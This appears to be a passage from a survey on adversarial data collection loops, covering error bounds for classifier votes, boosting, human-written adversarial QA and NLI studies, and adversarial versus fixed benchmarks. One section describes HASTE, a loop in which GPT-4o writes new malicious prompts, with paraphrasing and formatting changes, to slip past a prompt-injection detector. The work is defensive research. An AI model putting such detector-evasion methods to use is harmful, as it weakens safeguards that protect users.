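If e = 0.1, then e² = 0.01, so ignoring constants, the error falls from 10% to 1%. With the constant included, the guaranteed upper limit is 11%, which is no improvement. The guarantee becomes useful when e is below 1/11, or about 9%. At e = 0.01, the limit is 0.11%. The actual error may be much lower than these limits.

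If the starting distribution doesn't match the target distribution, the limit rises by 8ed, where d is the largest difference between the two in how often any pair of available classifiers disagrees. The limit is still of order e² if d is no larger than about e. If the starting data lack whole kinds of input, d can be much larger, and three rounds may bring little improvement.

### Why further rounds need not help

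Shirali and colleagues also prove that a loop can get stuck at an error of e²/8, no matter how many rounds it runs or how the developers weight the data or the votes. They show this by constructing a series of classifiers that all share a small set of errors.

In an example with e = 0.1, there are 800 equally common inputs, and each classifier gets 20 of them wrong. One of these is the same every time, and the other 19 are new. The shared input makes up 5% of each error distribution, so a new classifier that gets it wrong again has an error of at most 5% on any mixture of the data, within the 10% that the model allows. After 20 rounds, the series can reuse earlier classifiers and stay within 10%. The vote always gets the shared input wrong, so its error stays at 1/800, or 0.125%.

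This shows only that a loop can stall. The shared input is the sort of rare error that a loop should find. The challengers do find it in every round, but it has too little weight in the training data for retraining to correct the error.

Most real loops use only the newest classifier, for which the theory guarantees much less. By the fifth classifier, the starting data make up only a fifth of the equal mixture, so that classifier could misclassify up to a fraction 5e of ordinary inputs, or half of them if e = 0.1. The shrinking share of ordinary data causes this forgetting. If the developers kept that share at one half, the limit would stay at 2e in every round, or 20% for the same e. But the errors collected in earlier rounds would then have to share the other half of the mixture.

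Label noise makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of inputs have random labels and e is 1%. Any classifier disagrees with half of the random labels, so it appears to be wrong on 5% of all inputs, while its real errors make up at most another 1%. At least five sixths of the collected errors are therefore noise. When the developers mix these errors equally with the starting data, the share of randomly labelled inputs in the training data rises from 10% to at least 47%. Shirali and colleagues prove that this share can stay high for many rounds. Their model doesn't include a label check, which would remove some of these examples.

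Adding correctly labelled examples doesn't always improve a classifier. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) defines an adversary who sees a random training sample and can add any correctly labelled examples to it. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) proves that such an adversary can raise the error of methods that train classifiers on many subsamples and take a majority vote. The adversary adds enough copies of chosen examples that most subsamples contain one. This is a worst case, since a challenger in a loop isn't trying to spoil the training data, but it shows that a valid decoy can still be harmful.

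### Votes of votes

Shirali and colleagues' second design runs the three-classifier loop three times. After the first loop, the developers add the errors of its majority vote to the starting data for the second. For the third loop, they add the errors of both earlier votes to the starting data. The final prediction is a majority vote of the three loops' votes, so it depends on nine classifiers.

The table compares the two designs when the starting data match the target:

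| | One classifier | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the error | e | e² | e³ |
| e = 0.1, ignoring constants | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Proven limit | e | 11e² | 543e³ |
| Proven limit for e = 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 54% |
| Proven limit for e = 0.01 | 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |

The nine-classifier limit is lower than the three-classifier one only when e is below about 2%, and even then the developers need about three times as many rounds of data collection. One loop squares the error, but Shirali and colleagues prove that a loop of loops can get stuck at e³/2 instead of squaring it again to reach order e⁴.

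### The link to boosting

These votes resemble boosting, which combines several weak classifiers into a more accurate one. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that if a learner can always do slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution, then boosting can make its error as small as desired. The basic step also uses three classifiers:

1. Train A on the target distribution.
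2. Train B on a set in which A is wrong half the time and right half the time.
3. Train C on inputs where A and B disagree.
4. Take the majority vote.

In step 2, A's answers are only as accurate as coin flips, so B can't succeed by reversing them, as it could if it trained only on A's errors.

If each of the three classifiers has an error of at most a on its own training distribution, the error of their majority vote is at most 3a² − 2a³. For a = 0.1, this bound is 2.8%, the same as for three classifiers whose errors are independent. Treating the three as a single classifier and repeating the procedure lowers the bound to 0.23%, using nine classifiers.

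This is far better than the limit for Shirali and colleagues' nine classifiers, largely because of step 3. C's vote matters only when A and B disagree, and C trains on exactly those inputs. A loop that collects each classifier's errors doesn't build a set of these disagreements. Building one requires a large supply of labelled examples from the target distribution, which developers may not have if the inputs they need are rare.

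Shirali and colleagues also analyse a form of boosting that continues for many rounds. It keeps every classifier in a weighted vote and every input in the training distribution, with more weight on inputs that the vote gets wrong. After t rounds, the error is at most

exp(−(1 − 2e)² t / 2)

For e = 0.1, this falls to about 4% after 10 rounds and 0.2% after 20, and keeps approaching zero. They consider the method impractical for a loop because the developers would have to calculate weights over the whole set of possible inputs.

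### Simulated rounds

To test whether loops get stuck in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated them on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 examples sampled from SNLI. They first trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so they knew a perfect classifier existed. In each round they trained a new network of the same design, then gave more weight to the examples it got wrong.

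The experiment was run 100 times on CIFAR-10, for 25 rounds each, and 50 times on SNLI, for 20 rounds each. The average error of the majority vote never reached zero on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the runs differed from one another about as much in late rounds as in early ones.

A score based on the theoretical example partly predicted which runs would end badly. Early in each run, Shirali and colleagues measured how often the majority vote was wrong on examples that two classifiers both got wrong. This score correlated with the final error at 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. The vote's early error did not correlate significantly with its final error.

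The simulations are weaker evidence about loops with real challengers, because each round only reweighted a fixed set of examples, whereas a challenger would write new ones. The networks were also very small, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and a larger network might have learned the remaining examples. The longest loop with people that Shirali and colleagues knew of had run for 20 rounds.

### HASTE, a loop for prompt-injection detectors

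Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, tested repeated rounds on a detector of malicious prompts. HASTE was built at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and has six stages:

1. **Collection.** The developers gather about 4,500 known attacks and set some aside for a final test.
2. **Generation.** GPT-4o receives five examples and writes new attacks.
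3. **Evaluation.** GPT-4o responds to each new prompt, and a judge model scores how harmful the exchange is from 1 to 10.
4. **Refinement.** In some settings, a program paraphrases the prompts, changes details such as capitals and spacing, or puts them in another format.
5. **Data preparation.** The developers add an equal number of harmless prompts.
6. **Training and benchmarking.** They test the detector, collect its errors for the next iteration, and retrain it after iterations 5 and 10.

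Chen and colleagues call the attacks that the detector misses "hard negatives", although attacks are positive examples. The settings differ mainly in how many of the five examples in stage 2 are missed attacks. Plain generation uses none, balanced mining uses two, and full mining uses five.

The table shows percent accuracy. The middle columns give the original detector's accuracy, which started at 95.9%, on each iteration's new prompts. The last two columns give the retrained detector's accuracy on the held-out test, where the original detector scored 82.1%.

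| Setting | New prompts, iteration 1 | New prompts, iteration 10 | Held-out, iteration 5 | Held-out, iteration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 95.7 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| Plain, paraphrased | 67.4 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Plain, all changes | 71.8 | 71.8 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Balanced mining | 81.6 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Balanced, paraphrased | 57.7 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Balanced, all changes | 71.3 | 70.5 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
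| Full mining | 58.6 | 55.2 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Full, paraphrased | 37.0 | 31.8 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Full, all changes | 61.0 | 61.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 |

In the hardest setting, the original detector's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 31.8%, and 59 of those 64 points were lost in the first iteration. The detector was never retrained in this comparison, so the loop was static. Later iterations searched for weaknesses in the same detector, which may be why they found little more.

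Some of the fall may not come from missed attacks. Chen and colleagues give the minimum judge score for keeping a prompt as 2 in one place and 1 in another, and a minimum of 1 would exclude nothing. In the first iteration of plain generation, 65% of the prompts scored 1. That score covers both harmless prompts and attacks that GPT-4o refused, so if the minimum was 1, the new "attacks" could include mislabelled decoys.

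False alarms may also contribute, because the program changes the harmless prompts too. When Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to the held-out prompts, the original detector still recognised 92% to 98% of the attacks but only 28% of the harmless prompts. Full mining without changing the text avoids this problem but still reduced accuracy to 55.2%.

### What the harder examples bought

The held-out test has about 1,000 prompts, so an accuracy near 94% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The margin for the difference between two such scores is about two points if the errors are independent. All nine final scores lie between 92.8% and 94.4%, so no difference clearly exceeds sampling error. Because every detector was tested on the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison might detect smaller differences. But the largest gap is only about 16 prompts, and with nine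 settings some gaps will arise by chance.

By iteration 10, every setting had improved on the original detector by more than ten points. At iteration 5, plain generation was at least 11 points behind the other settings, which were already close to their final scores. Both differences are clearly larger than sampling error. However, plain generation scored slightly below the original detector at iteration 5, then gained almost 12 points by iteration 10. An unlucky training run could explain this dip, and repeated runs would show whether plain generation really improves later than the other settings.

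Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The original detector correctly classified 93% to 98% of the held-out attacks, depending on type, but only 70% of the harmless prompts. After five iterations of balanced mining, accuracy on harmless prompts rose to 90%, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the total gain. Detection of attacks rose by 0.4 to 6.2 points. The harmless half of the training data may therefore have mattered more than the difficulty of the attacks.

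On held-out prompts with all the changes applied, the same setting raised accuracy on harmless prompts from 28% to 90% but lowered detection of attacks by 4 to 10 points. These breakdowns may contain a mistake, because they are identical for balanced mining with and without changes to the training text, even though the overall scores of those two settings differ.

On this test, mining did not produce a better final detector. At most, it helped the detector improve faster, but paraphrasing without mining was just as fast, reaching 93.9% by iteration 5. In CHILLGuard, too, rewrites from an untuned generator produced more than half of the gain. Chen and colleagues argue that training on harder attacks may have made the detector more robust in ways their held-out test was too easy to reveal, and they propose harder tests. The most direct test would be to run the search again against each retrained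 detector and count how many new attacks it misses.

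## Training on adversarial examples compared with ordinary examples

HASTE compared easier attacks with harder ones, all written by a language model. Developers can also spend their budget on ordinary collection, where people write examples without trying to fool a model. Two controlled experiments with human writers, one on question answering and one on natural language inference, compared adversarial collection with ordinary collection, and their results seem to conflict on which is better.

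### A randomized study of question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a slightly more accurate model, and the third wrote questions without interacting with a model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers wrote five questions for each passage they saw and highlighted the answers.

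All workers earned $0.75 per passage. Those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, which could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, about 50,000 per group. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets that matched passage by passage. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, that passage contributed two questions to each set:

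- **Fooled:** the two questions that fooled BERT.
- **Random:** two of the same five questions, drawn at random.
- **Ordinary:** two questions about the same passage from the group with no model.

Each of these training sets had about 11,300 questions. The table shows results for a third model, RoBERTa, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The "existing data" are 23,100 earlier questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real web searches. The scores are averages over three older adversarial test sets and over datasets from other projects. DROP, one of the 12 datasets from other projects, has its own column because its writers also had to beat a model.

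| Training data | Adversarial sets | DROP | Other 11 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | 32.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random | 33.5 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Existing data only | 26.7 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Existing data and fooled | 36.9 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| Existing data and random | 37.0 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Existing data and ordinary | 28.7 | 40.2 | 48.4 |

Models trained on questions that fooled BERT scored 6 to 10 points higher on each adversarial set, and about 10 points higher on DROP, than models trained on ordinary questions. On the other 11 datasets, they scored an average of 7 points lower. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the existing data lowered the average score on those 11 datasets from 47.4 to 42.1.

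The gains also depended on the model. After training on questions that had fooled it, BERT scored 16.9 on the adversarial sets, slightly below the 17.7 it scored after training on ordinary questions, and it lost almost 10 points on the 12 outside datasets. ELECTRA gained nothing on the adversarial sets from training on questions written to fool it.

### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

The random set contains questions whose writers were trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. Comparing it with the ordinary set shows the effect of trying to fool the model, and comparing it with the fooled set shows the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it.

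Training on the random questions worked as well on the adversarial sets as training on the questions that fooled the model, so the whole gain came from the way people write when they face a model. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model lowered scores on the 11 outside datasets by almost 5 points. Nie and colleagues had already suggested that adversarial examples can be useful even if they don't fool the model.

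Errors in the recorded answers may explain part of the loss. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and a question with a wrong recorded answer usually counts as fooling the model, so the fooled set probably contains more of these errors than the random set.

The fooled set also covers a narrower range of questions. Kaushik and colleagues counted the opening words of the 1,130 questions in each validation set:

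| Question begins with | Fooled | Random | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, so writers who wanted the bonus had a reason to avoid asking for them. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then removed half of the remaining "when" questions. A model trained on the filtered set therefore has few examples of questions that are common elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers existing questions to edit, which would keep the mix of subjects closer to normal.

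Discarding failed attempts is also expensive. The fooled sets include about 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 questions written against BERT. Counting only base pay and bonuses, an ordinary question cost $0.15 and an average question from the BERT group cost about $0.19. Each question that fooled BERT cost about $0.70, including pay for the failed attempts.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In Kaushik and colleagues' study, the writers faced a model that did not change. Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data would do better if it were collected over many rounds against a model that kept improving. To make 20 rounds feasible, they used only ten passages from out-of-copyright books, including science, biography, history and fiction. They also reduced natural language inference to two labels, entailed or not entailed.

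They ran ordinary collection, a static loop and a dynamic loop side by side, with different workers in each. Every round had three steps:

1. Workers wrote 550 hypotheses for each method. Each worker wrote ten about one passage. In the two loops, workers saw the model's prediction after each hypothesis and earned a bonus for every confirmed error.
2. At least three other people labelled each hypothesis. It stayed if all three agreed or if four out of five did.
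3. In the dynamic loop, the researchers trained the model further on everything collected so far.

The model was a RoBERTa already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset. After 20 rounds, 6,900 to 7,700 verified hypotheses remained for each method.

For the final test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages, without a model in the loop. They removed 21 that crowd workers often labelled differently.

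The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on the dynamic loop's data had reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79% accurate. The static loop's model finished in between, and the differences between all three models were statistically significant. All three scored below people, who reached 93.2%.

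An example from the dynamic loop cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider the loop better value in the long run, since adding more ordinary data had almost stopped helping. But ordinary collection leads early on, and its lead lasts longer when the two methods are compared at equal spending, so a project with a small budget may do better without a model in the loop.

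### What changed in the examples

To find out why the dynamic loop won, Wallace and colleagues compared equal numbers of hypotheses from each method:

| | Ordinary | Static loop | Dynamic loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
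| Accuracy of a classifier that never sees the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed, among hypotheses that reuse the passage's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

They conclude that the dynamic loop's hypotheses are more varied, but those hypotheses are also 20% longer, and longer sentences contain more different words. The number of different words rose by only about 8% and different word pairs by 10%, so length could account for both increases. The lower similarity score is better evidence of variety, but the difference is small.

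The last two rows measure shortcuts. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should have to guess. Its accuracy was almost six points lower on the dynamic loop's data than on ordinary data, but the labels in the loop's data were also more evenly balanced. Always answering "not entailed" would be right about 58.5% of the time on ordinary data and 54.6% on the loop's data. The classifier beat that rule by 17 points on ordinary data and 15 on the loop's data, so most of this shortcut remained.

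The other shortcut, treating heavy reuse of the passage's words as a sign of entailment, almost disappeared in the dynamic loop's data. In the ordinary data, 41.5% of all hypotheses were entailed, compared with 54.2% of those that took more than 90% of their words from the passage. In the dynamic loop's data, the two figures were 45.4% and 47.3%.

Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, which nobody had tried to fool, on each collection. Its accuracy on the expert test rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the static loop and 85.8% with data from the dynamic loop. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the dynamic loop's data than with ordinary data. This advantage was smaller than RoBERTa's, but it shows that the benefit was not entirely specific to RoBERTa.

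None of the three collections helped on other texts. The three round-20 models scored about the same as the model they had started from on part of MultiNLI and on HANS, a dataset designed to detect classifiers that rely on shared words. The result on HANS is especially disappointing because the dynamic loop had nearly removed that shortcut from its own examples. A few thousand hypotheses about ten passages may have been too few to change what the model had learned from much larger datasets.

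### How strong the model in the loop should be

As a loop continues, its writers face increasingly strong models. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how this changes the data. Workers wrote questions to fool one of three models trained on SQuAD, a large set of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages. From weakest to strongest, the models were BiDAF (an older network without large-scale pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers kept only the questions that fooled the model, 12,000 for each model.

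Workers fooled BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. A batch of up to five questions took about nine minutes against BiDAF and eleven to twelve against the other two. Including worker training and checks, the project cost about $27,000, or $0.75 per question.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained new copies of RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind and measured word-overlap F1:

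| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Questions that fooled the weakest model were the best all-round training data. Training on them lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD by less than three points, raised its score on Natural Questions by four, and helped almost as much on the hardest test as training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself. Questions collected with stronger models in the loop were less useful as training data for ordinary questions.

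Bartolo and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a change in the questions. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. Questions written to fool stronger models relied more on outside knowledge and several steps of reasoning. Labeling mistakes may also contribute. When other people tried the validation and test questions, they could answer 88% of those that fooled BiDAF but only 83% of those that fooled RoBERTa. The researchers removed the unanswerable questions from these sets but did not check the training sets in the same way.

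A weak model may be unable to learn from its own errors. New copies of BiDAF trained on questions that had fooled the original scored 11.6 on test questions of the same kind and 20.9 on SQuAD. Copies trained on ordinary questions scored 15.7 and 54.3.

Some errors are also specific to one trained copy of a model. By design, each model in the loop got none of the collected questions exactly right. But when Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same designs on the same ordinary data with different random starting values, the new copies answered 12% to 19% of the test questions correctly. A classifier that is retrained and then retested on its own past errors will therefore show some improvement even if the new data had no effect.

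Mixing the adversarial questions with all 87,599 SQuAD training questions removed the drop in RoBERTa's SQuAD score. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD alone and 86.5 to 86.7 after training on any of the mixtures. In the mixtures, the questions that had fooled RoBERTa also became the most useful for the hardest test. RoBERTa scored 45.9 on that test after training with them, compared with 42.4 after training with the questions that had fooled BiDAF.

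This success may not carry over to other datasets, because Bartolo and colleagues tested the mixtures only on SQuAD and on their own adversarial sets. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, mixing in questions that had fooled a model also left RoBERTa's score on the existing dataset almost unchanged, at 72.6% instead of 73.5%. But its average on the 11 outside datasets fell by 5 points, a drop that testing on the existing dataset alone would have missed.

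### Why the results differ

The randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues and the 20-round experiment conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The randomized study ran only one round, and ordinary data also gave better results after the first round of the 20-round experiment. The theory of three-round loops assumes that challengers find each kind of error in proportion to how often it naturally occurs, but paid writers in a single round clearly did not.

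The tests also differed: Wallace and colleagues mainly tested on the ten passages that every model had trained on, while Kaushik and colleagues looked for improvement on other people's datasets. Neither study found a clear benefit on outside datasets. Adversarial data made no difference on those for inference and usually hurt performance on those for question answering, except DROP. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that imitating attackers improved results on later adversarial rounds, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell.

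The breadth of the source texts may matter most. The 20-round experiment collected about 700 verified hypotheses per passage, while the fooled set in the randomized study had about three questions per passage. When writing 700, writers can run out of easy tricks and start to cover harder ways of reasoning about the text. Collecting that many for each of 10,000 passages would take seven million examples. Far fewer might be enough if what a model learns from one passage carries over to others, but the results on MultiNLI and HANS give little reason to expect that.

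The studies also differ in how thoroughly they checked labels. Wallace and colleagues verified every training example, while Kaushik and colleagues verified only a fraction, so some of the harm in the randomized study may come from wrong answers rather than from adversarial writing.

The 20-round experiment is more relevant to a narrow task with stable inputs, such as questions about one company's policies, and many rounds of adversarial collection look worthwhile there. For a classifier that has to handle unfamiliar material, the randomized study suggests collecting ordinary examples first and keeping the writers' failed attempts as well as their successes.

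### Language models as writers

All three studies used human writers and models from 2020 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) reports that people now find it harder to fool question-answering systems. Examples written by a language model follow different patterns from those written by people and cost much less, so a comparison of adversarial and ordinary training data could now have a different result.

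Ordinary generated examples may be too easy to teach a classifier much. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that, for image classifiers with very little training data, generated pictures that resembled the real ones and showed the correct subject tended to be easier to classify than real pictures. Training on generated pictures did not consistently beat AugMix, a method that makes new training pictures without a generative model. These results support deliberately looking for examples that the classifier gets wrong, though even hand-selected pictures brought only modest gains.

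Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared targeted and untargeted examples in *VAULT*, an earlier paper on their automatic loop. Their small RoBERTa classifier reached 72.0% on MultiNLI after training on about 6,000 confirmed errors, but only 57.6% after training on GNLI, a set of 685,000 machine-written examples that did not target its errors.

Two problems weaken this comparison. Kazoom and colleagues list published results for other models trained on GNLI, and T5-Small, a smaller model, reached 82.2% on the same test. RoBERTa's 57.6% therefore probably reflects a problem with the training rather than with GNLI. The two sets also came from different generators and source texts. A fair control would take examples from the same generator and passages, check their labels the same way, and keep them whether or not they fooled the classifier.

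CHILLGuard came closer to such a control because the same generator wrote rewrites before and after tuning. Tuning added four to five points for the larger classifiers on the developers' own test set. HASTE found no clear difference by its tenth iteration. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail against a challenger that kept changing. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks, more than any other they tested, but the others had different training data, so the result doesn't show how much training against the challenger contributed.

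Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) held the budget fixed in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, but they trained small language models to solve maths and logic problems instead of training classifiers. In each round, the current small model attempted a set of problems, a selection rule picked 1,000 of them, and a stronger model wrote a new problem based on each. They then retrained the small model from its original state on everything generated so far. This worked better than generating all the problems in advance, and harder starting problems led to harder new ones.

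Simple selection rules worked best. Choosing problems where the model was unsure of its own answer worked better than choosing those where it was furthest from the correct answer. Asking a language model to judge each attempt took more compute and did worse. As in the randomized study, the examples a model gets most wrong weren't the best ones to train on. But selecting by uncertainty has the same weakness as active learning, because it misses problems the model gets wrong with confidence.

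## Adversarial test sets compared with fixed benchmarks

In the controlled comparisons, training on adversarial questions often raised scores on adversarial tests and lowered them on ordinary ones. Which result matters more depends on what each kind of test measures.

### What a fooling rate measures

A fooling rate is an error rate on inputs that a challenger chose to write. The error rate in use is the share of real traffic that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a blind spot covers 0.1% of a classifier's traffic, and the classifier errs on 90% of the inputs in it and on 1% of all others. The blind spot then adds only 0.09 percentage points to the error rate in use, but an attacker who knows about it can send nothing else:

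| Who writes the inputs | Share in the blind spot | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0.1% | 1.09% |
| A challenger who tries the blind spot half the time | 50% | 45.5% |
| An attacker who sends nothing else | 100% | 90% |

The classifier is the same in every row. None of the three figures is wrong, but only the first describes ordinary use.

A low error rate in use can also hide an unacceptable failure. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical test of a self-driving car on a million pictures of normal roads and one picture of a baby in front of the car. A policy of never stopping would score almost 100%.

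They tested image classifiers with a program that searches for bad viewing conditions. It takes a 3D object, such as a lamp, and varies the lighting and the camera position, using the classifier's earlier answers to choose what to try next. Shu and colleagues built one version with reinforcement learning and another with Bayesian optimization, which estimates from past trials where the classifier is likely to do worst. The table shows the average probability that one classifier, AlexNet, gave to the right category:

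| Search method | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| Bayesian optimization | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |

Reinforcement learning had found no weaknesses in AlexNet after 100 steps, and the classifier looked sound, but by 500 steps the search had found far worse conditions than the competing method. The score from an adversarial test therefore depends on the search method and the number of steps it runs, as well as on the classifier.

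### Converting one rate into the other

Developers can sometimes calculate the error rate in use from a challenger's examples. They use the density ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) from rejection sampling, where p is the traffic and q is the challenger's output. Instead of discarding examples, they keep all n of them and weight each error by its ratio:

error rate in use ≈ (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · errorᵢ

Here errorᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right.

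Of 1,000 examples from the challenger who tries the blind spot half the time, 500 are in the blind spot and produce 450 errors, each with a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002. The other 500 produce 5 errors, each with a weight of 99.9/50 = 1.998. The weighted total is 0.90 + 9.99 = 10.89 errors per 1,000, or 1.09%, which matches the first row of the table.

This works because the challenger also wrote plenty of ordinary examples. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 examples had come from the blind spot and only 10 from elsewhere. Each of those 10 would have a weight of 99.9. About nine times out of ten, the classifier would get all 10 right and the estimate would be 0.09%. Otherwise, one or more errors would push it to at least 10%. The estimates would average 1.09%, the correct figure, but no single estimate would be close to it. If every example comes from the blind spot, the test set provides no information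 about the other 99.9% of traffic.

The weights are also valid only if the challenger's examples of each kind are typical of that kind. If users' messages in the blind spot are milder than the decoys, the classifier may err on 30% of them rather than 90%. And the developers need a record of the attempts that failed to fool the classifier, which the Adversarial NLI test sets, for instance, leave out.

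Finally, a test-set error rate may not convert to a stable error rate on real traffic, because the traffic itself may change. Shirali and colleagues point out that a classifier with 95% accuracy can still do badly if real use concentrates on a small part of the distribution. Attackers cause this kind of concentration, so a spam filter's or guardrail's error rate on last month's traffic may be a poor predictor of next month's.

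### The case against adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that examples chosen because one model fails on them make a poor benchmark for comparing models. A new model can score well by making fewer errors than the attacked model or just by making different ones, because the test contains few inputs on which only the new model fails.

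Suppose model A is wrong on 10% of inputs and model B on 20%, and their errors are independent. On a test built from A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. On a test built from B's errors, B scores 0% and A scores 90%. The ranking therefore depends on which model was attacked. Bowman and Dahl worry that researchers could exploit this, for example by training a new model only on text that the attacked model never saw, so that the two make different mistakes.

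Critics also object that an adversarial test set can leave out whole skills the attacked model has already mastered, so a new model might lack one of these skills without losing any points.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models and four datasets. They used a form of adversarial filtering that removes easy examples without writing new ones. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples, discards the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. They filtered each test set separately with each model, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

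Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model filtered it. Filtering most lowered the performance of the model used as the filter. Nearly every model fell in the rankings on a test it had filtered, usually by several places, and none rose.

The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, but this is weaker evidence of unfairness. When all 18 models score between 35% and 45% on a task where guessing gets 33%, a few examples can change a model's rank, so some reshuffling would happen even with a fair filter.

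The filtered tests also contained more examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models turns on the most disputed labels.

There is less evidence about tests written by people, because few exist and they targeted few models. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, whose writers had tried to fool RoBERTa-Large, a newly trained copy of RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. Only the largest DeBERTa models did better.

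Scores on adversarial test sets are also hard to compare over time. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes their target as a moving goalpost. It warns that annotators may focus on a few traits of the model they attack, and that a large number of adversarial examples may give rare events too much weight. Fooling rates change with the source texts and the writers' skill, as they did in Adversarial NLI and the hate-speech project. Developers can make scores comparable by freezing each round and testing every later model on it, but this turns the round into a fixed benchmark.

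### What fixed benchmarks miss

Bowman and Dahl accept much of the complaint about fixed benchmarks. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018, and according to Kiela and colleagues it saturated within a year, meaning that models scored too high for it to show further progress. The organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked for new tasks in 2019 but had to exclude most submissions because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. Yet models that scored this well still failed simple tests of the same skills.

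Bowman and Dahl propose improving fixed tests with careful labels and far more examples. This becomes more expensive as models improve, because further gains take more examples to detect. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in 20, and so does raising it from 98% to 98.1%, but they estimate that detecting the second change takes about a hundred times as many test examples. A simple sampling calculation gives a factor of about 12, because scores near 100% also vary less by chance. By their estimate, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

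Once a test is published, its questions and answers can also end up in the web text used to train later language models, which may then score well from memory. Newly written examples avoid this problem, whether or not their writers are trying to fool a model.

Even a larger or newer fixed test can still miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million inputs, a random test of 100,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of including it. Kiela and colleagues argue that for critical systems the worst case is more interesting than the average one, and a challenger can look for it directly.

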